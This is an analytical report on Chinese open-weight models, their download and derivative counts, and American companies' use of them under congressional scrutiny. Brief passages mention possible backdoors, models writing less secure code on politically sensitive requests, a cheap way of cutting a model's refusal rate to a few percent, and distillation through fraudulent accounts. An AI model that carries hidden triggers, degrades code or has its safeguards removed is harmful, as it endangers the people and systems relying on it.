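# Do Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen keep the global AI stack integrated?

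## The AI stack, open-weight models and the question of a split

Chinese companies publish some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the world, and anyone may download them for free. The best known come from DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, and from the technology group Alibaba, whose models are called Qwen. Developers in the United States and many other countries build products on these models. Meanwhile, the US government restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and the Chinese government supports domestic replacements for American technology. Observers disagree about whether free Chinese models hold the world's AI technology together or make a split more likely.

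The *AI stack* is the set of layers that an AI product needs. From bottom to top, they are chips; data centres and cloud services, which rent out computing power; the software frameworks that developers use to build and run models; the model itself; and the application that a customer sees. The stack is *integrated* as long as products freely combine layers from the United States, China and other countries. It could instead split into a US-led and a China-led stack, where choosing a Chinese model would mean also taking Chinese chips and cloud services. The consultancy BCG (2026) believes the split is under way, with each country building a stack to reduce its dependence on the other and the two becoming less compatible as a result.

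### The layers in one product

Suppose a travel company in California wants an assistant to answer customers' questions. Its engineers download a Qwen model from Hugging Face, the US-based platform where most open-weight models are available. They train it further on the company's old support conversations, using PyTorch, a framework that began at Meta. Then they run the result on Nvidia chips in an American data centre and offer it to customers through a chat window under the company's name. Airbnb does much the same with Qwen, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

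| Layer | In the example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Chat assistant under the company's brand | American |
| Model | Qwen, with further training by the company | Chinese, adapted in the US |
| Software framework | PyTorch | American |
| Download platform | Hugging Face | American |
| Data centre and cloud | Rented servers in the US | American |
| Chips | Nvidia processors | American design |

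Only the model is Chinese, and Alibaba, which made it, has little to do with the product. Alibaba has no contract with the company and receives no money from it. Customers' questions go only to the American data centre, so neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government sees them. Neither can switch the assistant off, because the model runs on servers that the company controls, without any contact with Alibaba. The downloaded version keeps working even if Alibaba changes its terms for later ones.

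Alibaba does keep some influence through its training choices. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), points out that developers who want to offer a model legally in China must follow content rules from the cleaning of its training data onwards. The model's answers to foreign users may therefore reflect the Chinese state's preferences, although investigators have found the censorship fairly easy to remove. The Stanford group knew of no verified case of a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system. Alibaba also decides whether to release the next version publicly, and Beijing can overrule it. Without a new public version, the company in California would still have a working model, but it would slowly fall behind.

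All this changes if the company sends its customers' questions to DeepSeek's or Alibaba's servers through an API (an online connection between two companies' software) instead of downloading the model. Even if the model is the same, the Chinese supplier then handles the data, which may travel to China, and can end the service at any time.

American suppliers can also cut off access to their models. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its Claude models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. No order from Beijing could disable the downloaded Qwen. Washington has more control over the Californian assistant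 than Beijing does, because the company, the platform and the data centre all fall under American law.

### Weights, licences and distillation

The files that the engineers downloaded contain *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable software and chips can run the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights its maker has published. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term *open source* for models that also come with their training data and code, such as OLMo from the American institute Ai2. DeepSeek and Qwen are therefore open-weight, even when headlines call them open source. Outsiders can use *closed models*, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, only through the owner's app or API. These differences affect how much users depend on a model's maker. Someone with only the weights can run and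 alter the model indefinitely, but cannot retrace how the maker produced it or repeat the process to make a successor.

A *derivative*, or fine-tune, is a model made by further training or adapting a published one. The travel company's assistant contains one. Derivatives are popular because the original developer has already done the expensive part of the work. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) estimates that a firm can adapt a strong base model in days, while building one from nothing would take months. Derivatives can be hard to trace because a company may keep its derivative private, or rename it and put it inside another product without disclosing the original.

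Whether a company may do this depends on the licence, the contract that comes with the weights. A *permissive licence* lets anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. The two common ones are the MIT License, which DeepSeek chose for R1, and Apache 2.0, which Alibaba chose for Qwen3. Apache 2.0 also protects users against patent claims by the licensor. Other developers write their own terms, such as requiring businesses above a certain revenue to sign a separate agreement. Lambert notes that much of this has never been tested in court.

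*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them, which is far cheaper than teaching it the same skills from the beginning. DeepSeek did this with R1. It used R1's worked solutions to train smaller models that it had taken from Qwen and from Meta's Llama family, so that American weights ended up carrying a Chinese model's way of reasoning. (Luong's table of Chinese models lists R1 itself as built on Qwen and Llama, which confuses it with these smaller offshoots.)

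MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports that in April 2026 the White House accused China of distilling closed American models on an industrial scale without their owners' consent. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models together with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models. If those findings are correct, knowledge flows in both directions between the United States and China at the model layer, and American companies regard part of that flow as theft.

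### How the lead in open models passed to China

The first open-weight models were Western. Meta published LLaMA in February 2023 and the French company Mistral released its first model that September. Many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama. By 2024 DeepSeek and Alibaba were publishing capable models of their own, but these drew little notice outside the field until January 20, 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. R1 came close to the best American systems and was cheap to run, even though US export controls had cut China off from the most powerful chips. Investors feared that good AI might need less hardware, and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of value of any company in US stock market history. R1 appealed to developers because, as Meinhardt and colleagues describe it, it was free to use and adapt,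 and good enough for many purposes. By September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face. Meta held back the largest of its Llama 4 models. OpenAI published open weights in August 2025 and Meta has since added Muse Spark Open, but most of the notable releases on Lambert's timeline for 2026 are Chinese, including Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and the GLM-5 series from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu).

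### A tie, a dependence or an export

Those who think the models connect the two sides start from a difference between hardware and software. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) explains that Washington can restrict access to hardware because advanced chips, the machines that make them and the memory they need all pass through a few chokepoints. Published models have no such chokepoint. People around the world already run DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and nobody can recall the weights. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) likewise describes collaboration across national borders, in which developers repeatedly reuse Qwen as a component. Meinhardt and colleagues add that outsiders can examine an open model more closely than a closed one, and they favour selective contact with Chinese laboratories on safety.

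The argument is strong for existing copies, because released weights cannot be recalled. It is weaker for the relationship as a whole, because past releases do not guarantee that developers will keep releasing new versions or that users will remain free to adopt them.

The House committees compare the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned against network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The committees' chairmen expect AI models to be a worse problem because an adapted and renamed model is harder to find than a radio mast. Luong shares the concern about what she calls "long-term dependency" on Chinese base models, with their built-in censorship and possible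 security flaws.

On this reading, the models' popularity causes the split, because each new user gives Washington another reason to act. The committees already want Chinese models kept out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a US government panel has also approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

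Still, the Huawei comparison is imperfect. A mobile network needs spare parts and updates from its manufacturer for years, while the travel company could keep running its copy of Qwen without further support from Alibaba. How hard a model is to replace also depends heavily on how it is used. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could drop most of the others almost immediately.

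On the remaining reading, which concerns the rest of the world more than the United States, the free model is the first layer of a Chinese stack and the paid layers follow. CEPA's *Why China’s Open Source Message Wins* warns that a country can download a model for free and still end up dependent on chips and cloud services. There is some evidence that China intends this. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and quotes researchers at a state academy who describe the approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Huawei also provides a sales channel, and has marketed DeepSeek as part of its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere on the continent.

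Luong makes the fullest case for this reading. She warns that Chinese models could become the "foundational infrastructure" of AI development worldwide if developers everywhere start from them by default. She also lists existing Chinese counterparts in the neighbouring layers: Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore for PyTorch, Gitee for GitHub, and Alibaba's ModelScope for Hugging Face. She thinks the lead could grow through the two loops in her title. In one, developers who download Chinese models publish derivatives, and Chinese laboratories learn from them. In the other, Chinese factories that run small models produce industrial data, which goes into better models. She thinks chip controls do little against the factory loop because small models can run on modest chips.

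Foreign users like the travel company, which publish no derivatives and send no data to China, contribute to neither loop. Users can also adopt the weights without the other Chinese layers. A government that distrusts Huawei's cloud can run the same DeepSeek files elsewhere if it has the servers, which many poorer countries lack. Meinhardt and colleagues therefore tie the degree of dependence to how many layers the seller bundles together. They do not settle on one reading, and ask for better data on who runs what, and on whose machines.

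### Three tests

The readings can all be right about different customers, so answering the question requires evidence of actual use. A sensible order is to ask whether people outside China use the models at all, then whether they combine them with American or other foreign layers, and finally whether that combination can last.

*Use across borders* is the easiest to measure. Hugging Face counts downloads and derivatives, and some services that pass requests on to many models publish each model's token share, its fraction of all the text they process. High figures would show that Chinese models are used abroad, but they would not show integration, because a bank in Johannesburg that rents DeepSeek on Huawei's cloud is a foreign user of a largely Chinese stack.

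Download counts cannot show *mixing of layers*, because they do not record which chips a model later runs on. That evidence has to come from companies, investors and laboratories that disclose what they have built. The Californian assistant is a clear example of such mixing, with one Chinese layer among American ones.

*Durability* depends on developers, Washington and Beijing. Developers may stop publishing models or attach new conditions, Washington may forbid their use, and Beijing may forbid their export. A rule can even restrict mixing without restricting use. The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 would cover the deployment of certain models on servers abroad but exempt access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could then keep using Chinese models as much as before, but on Chinese terms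 and often on Chinese machines. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, have completed the registration for open release, so Beijing has not ruled it out. In August, Webster (2026) judged in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had yet to decide how to balance openness against control.

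## Download, derivative and usage counts, and the ATOM Project's warning

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) is the fullest count of who builds and downloads open-weight models. Nathan Lambert helped build Ai2's OLMo and runs the newsletter Interconnects, where Florian Brand also works. The report covers about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026. It leaves out image generators and small models that only sort or index text, because these are downloaded often but don't have much influence on the field. It counts any request for a model's files on Hugging Face as a download, whether a person or a program makes it. It assigns each model to the country where its maker is headquartered, so a Qwen download in Chicago counts for China.

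By March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. The Chinese total had been only 97 million a year earlier, and it passed the American total in late July 2025. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for most of the Chinese downloads, with 942 million, about twice as many as Meta's Llama. DeepSeek had reached only 128 million in January.

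The share of new derivatives built on Chinese models also rose, from about 10% in November 2023 to 70% by February 2026, when nearly all of those derivatives were built on Qwen.

Part of the steep rise in downloads may come from a change in counting method. Until July 2025 Lambert and Brand filtered suspicious spikes out of the data, and from August they added unfiltered counts. Roughly three quarters of the Chinese total dates from after the change. However, the same change applied to American models, and it does not affect the derivative figures.

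Later figures show Qwen even further ahead. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), cites an August Hugging Face report of about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 alone, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. These numbers are not directly comparable with Lambert and Brand's, because Hugging Face probably includes types of model that they exclude. Alibaba's own figure of more than 3 billion covers all years and includes downloads from other platforms, such as ModelScope.

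The number of Qwen derivatives also depends on who counts them. Hugging Face's August report, which Constellation Research quotes, gives 151,448, or 2.6 times Meta's total. The same week, Fortune (2026) published Alibaba's figure of more than 300,000. Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn report. That growth is consistent with the roughly 200 new derivatives a day that Hugging Face observed earlier in the year.

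### Why the shares differ

Other researchers report much smaller Chinese shares. Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues (2025) find 17.1% for China and 15.8% for the United States in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Hugging Face (2026) gives China 41% in its spring report on open source. Shah (2025), in *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, summarises a study by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Lambert and Brand also use OpenRouter data, but get over 70%. These figures differ mostly because they have different denominators.

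| Count | Period | Chinese share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand, downloads | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | File requests for about 1,500 language models |
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | Downloads of recent models of every type, at most one per user, model and day |
| Hugging Face, spring report | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | Downloads on Hugging Face |
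| Lambert and Brand, OpenRouter | January 2026 | 72.7% | Tokens that went through the ten most-used open models |
| OpenRouter and a16z | Peak in 2025 | Nearly 30% | Tokens that went through all models on OpenRouter, open and closed |

Longpre and colleagues include image, speech and video models, and they credit each download to whoever uploaded the file. As a result, more than half of the downloads in their table are credited to unaffiliated users and international online groups. Many of these uploaders compress or adapt large companies' models, so the 17.1% excludes some files that contain Chinese weights.

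*China is winning the open source AI race*, from daily.dev, gives the American share in Hugging Face's count as 36.5%. That leaves less than a quarter for everyone else, so Hugging Face presumably treated the unaffiliated uploads differently. China has 52% of combined Chinese and American downloads in Longpre and colleagues' count and 53% in Hugging Face's. Lambert and Brand also had the two countries nearly level in August 2025. All three counts are thus compatible with a small Chinese lead in 2025, and the large lead comes from the months after that.

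They disagree more about how the Chinese companies rank. In Longpre and colleagues' table, DeepSeek's own uploads account for 9.6% of downloads and Qwen's for 4.6%, whereas Lambert and Brand rank Qwen above DeepSeek. One likely reason is that Longpre and colleagues ignore repeated requests by the same user on the same day.

The figure of over 70% on OpenRouter excludes closed models. Lambert and Brand looked only at the ten most popular open models each month, and the Chinese share among these rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months. OpenRouter's study with a16z covered 100 trillion tokens from both open and closed models. Chinese open models peaked at nearly 30% of those tokens and averaged 13% over 2025, about the same average as open models from the rest of the world. Closed models handled around 70%. The "global usage" in Shah's headline is therefore the peak share on one service.

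By July 2026, the six most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. The list ranks individual models, so a company's top model can rank below those of several rivals that each have a smaller share of total usage.

OpenRouter's figures on its users are its most useful evidence about use across borders. The United States, Singapore and Germany each accounted for more tokens than China, and only about 5% of requests were in Chinese. Most of OpenRouter's demand for Chinese models must therefore come from outside China, unless many Chinese users write in English or connect through Singapore. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because its model selection and user base are limited and it attracts people who want models that have no API elsewhere. Its data is still better evidence of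 foreign use than download totals, which do not separate foreign users from Chinese ones. Hugging Face notes that developers tend to use models from their own region most, so some of Qwen's downloads must come from within China.

### What a download can hide

If the travel company in California downloads Qwen once, keeps the files on its own servers and answers a million customers, Hugging Face records one download. If a programmer's script fetches a small Qwen model every night to test software, it produces 365 downloads in a year without serving a single customer. Counting at most one download per user per day would not help, because the script runs only once a day. Longpre and colleagues mention a real case in which the widely used program vLLM kept fetching an old Meta model for its automated tests, although hardly anyone used the model itself.

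Small models gain the most from this. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (individual weights) account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026 six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Some of these downloads reflect real demand, because small models are cheap and run on ordinary computers, but nobody knows how many.

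Download counts probably understate the use of large models such as DeepSeek's, however, because cloud companies store a copy and serve many customers from it. The counts also leave out downloads from platforms other than Hugging Face. Adding ModelScope would raise the total for Chinese models, but most of the added downloads would probably come from users in China, so they would be little evidence that the models connect China with other countries.

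Lambert and Brand answer that every other source of usage data follows the same trend as the downloads. This is true of countries, since China's share rose in downloads, derivatives and OpenRouter tokens, but not of companies. Qwen dominates downloads, while DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi led the open models on OpenRouter in January 2026. One Xiaomi model went from nothing to 27.2% of open-model tokens within about a month of its release, with no comparable rise in downloads. The lead of Chinese models as a group is therefore well supported, but the 942 million downloads are a poor measure of how much Qwen is used.

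### Adoption among models of the same size

To make comparisons fairer, Lambert and Brand propose the *Relative Adoption Metric* (RAM). They sort models into seven size classes and compare each model with others in its class at the same age:

RAM = the model's downloads after *t* days ÷ the tenth-highest download count in its size class after *t* days

A score above 1 means that a model has more downloads than the tenth-placed model in its class had at the same age. The score uses tenth place rather than the average because one very popular model can raise an average about tenfold. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-highest count in its class at that age was 500,000, so its score is 2.4 million ÷ 500,000 = 4.8.

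| Model | Maker | Downloads after 30 days | Tenth-highest in class | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | 2.4 million | 500,000 | 4.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 2.7 million | about 206,000 | 13.1 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | Nvidia | 3.1 million | about 207,000 | 14.9 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 4.4 million | about 218,000 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 114,000 | about 219,000 | 0.5 |

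Qwen3.5-4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had almost the same number of downloads after a month, but large models normally get far fewer, so gpt-oss-120b's result is much more unusual. After 180 days it still had 20 times the tenth-highest count in its class. By May 2026 it had 37.8 million downloads, while the next model of similar size, from Mistral, had 6.1 million. Developers who need a model of that size will evidently use an American one when a good one exists.

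The metric is only as reliable as the download counts it uses. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days, below the mark for its class, but 16 million by late May. Either many users adopted it late or an automated system began downloading it, and the metric does not distinguish between these cases.

### The warning behind the counts

Lambert was already advocating for an American open model before starting these counts. In July 2025, Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project* announced that Lambert's goal for the next few years was an American model of DeepSeek's size, built within two years and published with its weights, training data and code. Lambert estimated the cost at $100 million to $500 million and thought success very unlikely on current trends. Without such a model, Lambert feared, users would have to choose between closed American models and freely available Chinese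 ones that are hard to trust. Nobody can prove that a Chinese model will never plant a weakness in the code it writes, and further training by an American company does not remove the doubt. Lambert also expected Chinese models to gradually shift towards a rival software ecosystem because the chip restrictions push their makers that way.

A month later this became the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models. Its founding text, Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, warned that the United States had lost its lead in the performance and adoption of open models and would fall further behind. China had at least five laboratories whose open models equalled or beat the best American one, while the United States relied mainly on Meta. Lambert asked for at least one American laboratory that trains open models on 10,000 or more leading chips, and preferably several. Lambert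 thought spreading the same money over many small projects would not work because none of them could train a leading model.

The main reason was research, which needs models that academics can examine and retrain. Lambert credited earlier American openness with advances such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. By 2025, much of the work on a popular new training method used Qwen. Lambert expected ideas, talent and business to follow the models, and compared the free Chinese releases to dumping subsidised exports below cost.

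The counts support the claim about adoption. In Lambert and Brand's data, China's lead grew from 23 million downloads in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026. Longpre and colleagues and Hugging Face, who have no such campaign to promote, also put China ahead. The claim about performance also held, at least up to early 2026. On two public rankings, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in late 2024 and stayed ahead.

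It is much less clear that the United States is losing AI research as a whole. The share of derivatives shows that people who adapt models mostly start from Qwen. 凤凰网 reports that at the most recent editions of three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one. Open models therefore matter to researchers, but neither figure shows where the next important idea will come from. Closed models, the best of which are American, also still processed most of the text on OpenRouter in 2025.

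The same numbers can also be read as evidence of integration. Hugging Face found that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that Americans released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Some were fine-tuned, and others were compressed or adapted to particular hardware. Nvidia and AMD published the most new models that year, over 200 each, many of them tuned to run well on their own chips. An American chip maker that prepares a Chinese model for its processors connects two layers of the stack and has a commercial reason to continue. Hugging Face also notes that Chinese laboratories now release models with explicit support for Chinese chips, which is some evidence for Lambert's fear of a separate Chinese ecosystem.

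### The American answer in 2026

American companies were slow to respond with large open models. From January to July 2026, the largest Chinese open model released each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of those seven months, no original American open model reached 130 billion. The two that did were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines. Many more followed in the autumn, including Reflection AI's Beam, Inkling 2 Small and, on December 1, Nemotron 4 Super and Amazon's Ergo.

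Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, calls Ergo the best American open-weight model in a while. It scores 38 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro score in the low 30s and low 40s respectively. The two countries' best open models are a few points apart, and American models have overtaken some Chinese releases from the summer. Lambert also reports that Amazon's chief executive described customers who want a good open model and worry about long-term dependence on China. The ATOM Project makes a similar argument. But Ergo's licence requires some users to share revenue with Amazon, and Lambert does not yet know whether this earns enough for such models to keep being released.

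Few developers have switched to the new American models so far. Ifeng (凤凰网) lists 2.44 million downloads for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and 1.25 million for a new open model from Meta, while Qwen had 153.6 million in February alone. The comparison is unfair to the American models because they are new, but a shift toward them would first have to appear among new derivatives, and Qwen still gains about 200 of those a day.

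Open models from both countries remain behind the best closed ones. Hugging Face puts the gap at two to five months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about four. The gap depends heavily on the task. In a test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved 69% of the problems, one percentage point less than Claude Fable 5, and GLM-5.3 did so at less than a third of the cost. In a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, expects open models to stay behind and sees them as a complement to closed models, one that companies can adapt to their own work.

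The goal of full openness is further away. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none of their makers had published the full recipe for the training data. Lambert has founded Trillium Labs, which *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026) describes as a non-profit for *post-training*, the later stage in which developers turn a general model into a useful or specialised one. Post-training needs far less computing power than the ATOM Project asked for, but it has to start from a model that someone else has trained, and the strongest open models are still Chinese.

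## Reports from companies, investors and laboratories

Figures from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, imply that 16–24% of start-ups pitching to the firm use a Chinese open model. He said that 20–30% of them use open models, and that 80% of those use Chinese ones. The 80% is the best-known figure on American start-ups and Chinese models. In August 2025 *The Economist* quoted Casado as seeing an 80% chance that a start-up pitching to a16z uses a Chinese open model, which most people took to mean 80% of all applicants. He later corrected that reading.

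The uncorrected version kept circulating after the correction. Three months later, VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley’s Lunch* (2025) still applied the figure to all of a16z's pitches. Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models* extended it from one firm's applicants to new AI start-ups in general, and changed "using" a model to being built on one. A start-up can use a small Qwen model to sort its email without being built on a Chinese model.

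Even the corrected figure is one partner's impression of the companies that approach one Californian firm. Software startups watch their costs closely and have few customers who ask where a model comes from, so they probably use Chinese models more than banks or hospitals do.

Casado's colleague Anjney Midha told a conference in Riyadh in October 2025 that powerful open models were "really China's game right now", apart from those of France's Mistral and a few small American ones. Nolan reported in *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’* (2025) that Midha expected a wave of American open-weight models within three to five months. Most of the large ones took about a year to appear. In January 2026 a16z promoted an interview with Beyang Liu of the coding company Sourcegraph, *From Code Search to AI Agents* (a16z, 2026), by claiming that every competitive open coding model Liu's team had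 tested came from Chinese laboratories.

a16z stands to gain from this message. Midha had campaigned against state AI laws, including New York's RAISE Act, and in its text on the Sourcegraph interview, a16z blames fear of regulation for the American retreat from open models. Casado also led a16z's investment in Cursor, according to 20VC's *Martin Casado on Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2025), and Cursor later built its main model on a Chinese one. Other investors have reason to play down open models. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, and Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) describes how cheap open models threaten the returns on that money. Investors see many companies early, but named deployments are firmer evidence than investors' accounts.

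### Three American deployments

The two House committees that investigated Chinese models obtained unusually detailed accounts from three companies.

| Company | Chinese model | Task | Where it runs | Attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models | Answering guests and hosts, summarising support cases | US-based service providers | Speed and price |
| DoorDash | Kimi K2.6, among others | Simpler parts of code review | Servers that DoorDash pays for | Quality and price |
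| Anysphere | Kimi K2.5 with further training | Base of the coding model Composer 2 | Through Fireworks AI, an American host | A strong base to specialise |

Airbnb's assistant, which uses Qwen, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and a second Qwen model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The customer service agent combines Qwen with other models, 13 in all, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. After House committees wrote to Airbnb, he spoke instead of a variety of open models, some of them American. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a company under investigation would prefer the second.

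DoorDash reviews code with both a Chinese and an American model, sending simpler work to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5. ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* (2026) reports that in DashBench, DoorDash's own test, this pair did better than the Anthropic models the company had been using and cost less. Kimi therefore replaced Anthropic's models only for the simpler work. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported that the start-up Lindy had dropped Anthropic's tools altogether.

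Anysphere, the maker of the coding platform Cursor, went furthest in adapting a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. It first trained the model further on material closer to programming, then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The resulting model, Composer 2, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Anysphere presents Composer 2 as evidence that a company can reach the frontier of coding by specialising a strong general model.

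When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not tell customers that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi. An outside developer identified the base model, and Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger then called the omission a "miss". eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base. That share is a fair measure of Cursor's effort but not of Composer 2's dependence on Kimi, because the later training had to start from a capable model.

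Chinese models also reach American businesses through the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to *House lawmakers are pressing DoorDash* (Tolomia, 2026). A customer can therefore add a Chinese model to its product without dealing with anyone in China, and the American cloud company earns the hosting fee.

### How the House committees investigated

The committees opened their investigation on April 29, 2026, with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, and wrote to DoorDash in July. They requested documents and briefings but issued no subpoenas in these letters. Over seven months they also reviewed internal evaluations, received classified briefings and met federal agencies, AI developers and academics. The three companies had attracted attention through Chesky's interview, a DoorDash co-founder's post on X and the discovery about Composer 2, and were not drawn from a sample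 of American companies. The committees call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive".

The cases show how companies use Chinese models, but the claim that use is widespread needs other evidence. The committees cite the 41% share of downloads in Hugging Face's spring count. In April the chairmen also cited estimates that Chinese models had grown from about 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% a year later, but they didn't say how workloads were measured. The 30% figure is close to the peak share on OpenRouter, a single service, and may be that share presented as a global one.

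The finding about why companies choose Chinese models is better supported. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) quotes a letter in which the chairmen accept that companies choose these models for cost, performance and customisation, and to avoid relying on a few closed suppliers. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

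The committees' security concerns are about what a model might do regardless of where it runs. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. That would matter more to Cursor and DoorDash than to a company that uses a model to summarise support calls. The committees also report that someone with $4,400 could reduce the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. This makes the model more useful to criminals, but barring companies such as Airbnb from using it would not stop criminals from downloading it.

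Chesky answered the charge about data by telling Bloomberg that Airbnb is not Alibaba's customer and gives no data to Chinese companies, in interviews reported by Lung in *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*. The committees agree that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. But his reply does not address flaws inside the model. ComplexDiscovery adds that self-hosting alone does not prove that data stays on a company's servers, because the surrounding software may still send it elsewhere.

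Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, thinks a model's origin should matter less if the model has the right licence and a community that would notice faults. However, nobody can yet inspect a trillion weights the way a community can inspect program code, line by line. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) call the committees' inquiry political and expect it to raise costs for American companies and consumers. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies sides with the committees, arguing in Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that companies will always neglect security for a lower initial price.

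### Replacing a model and replacing a radio

The chairmen are right, in their comparison with Huawei, that a model is harder to find than a radio. A carrier knows which masts carry Huawei equipment, but a company that bought Cursor in March 2026 could not tell from the launch material that it was running a model derived from Kimi. The committees' proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, is meant to address this problem.

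Once a company knows where the model is, though, removing it is usually easier than removing telecom equipment, because no hardware has to be replaced. Engineers direct requests to another model, check the results and delete the old files. DoorDash could make most of its replacements quickly because it already has a benchmark for comparing models and a system that divides work between them. It had recently used both to replace the American models in its code reviewer with a partly Chinese pair.

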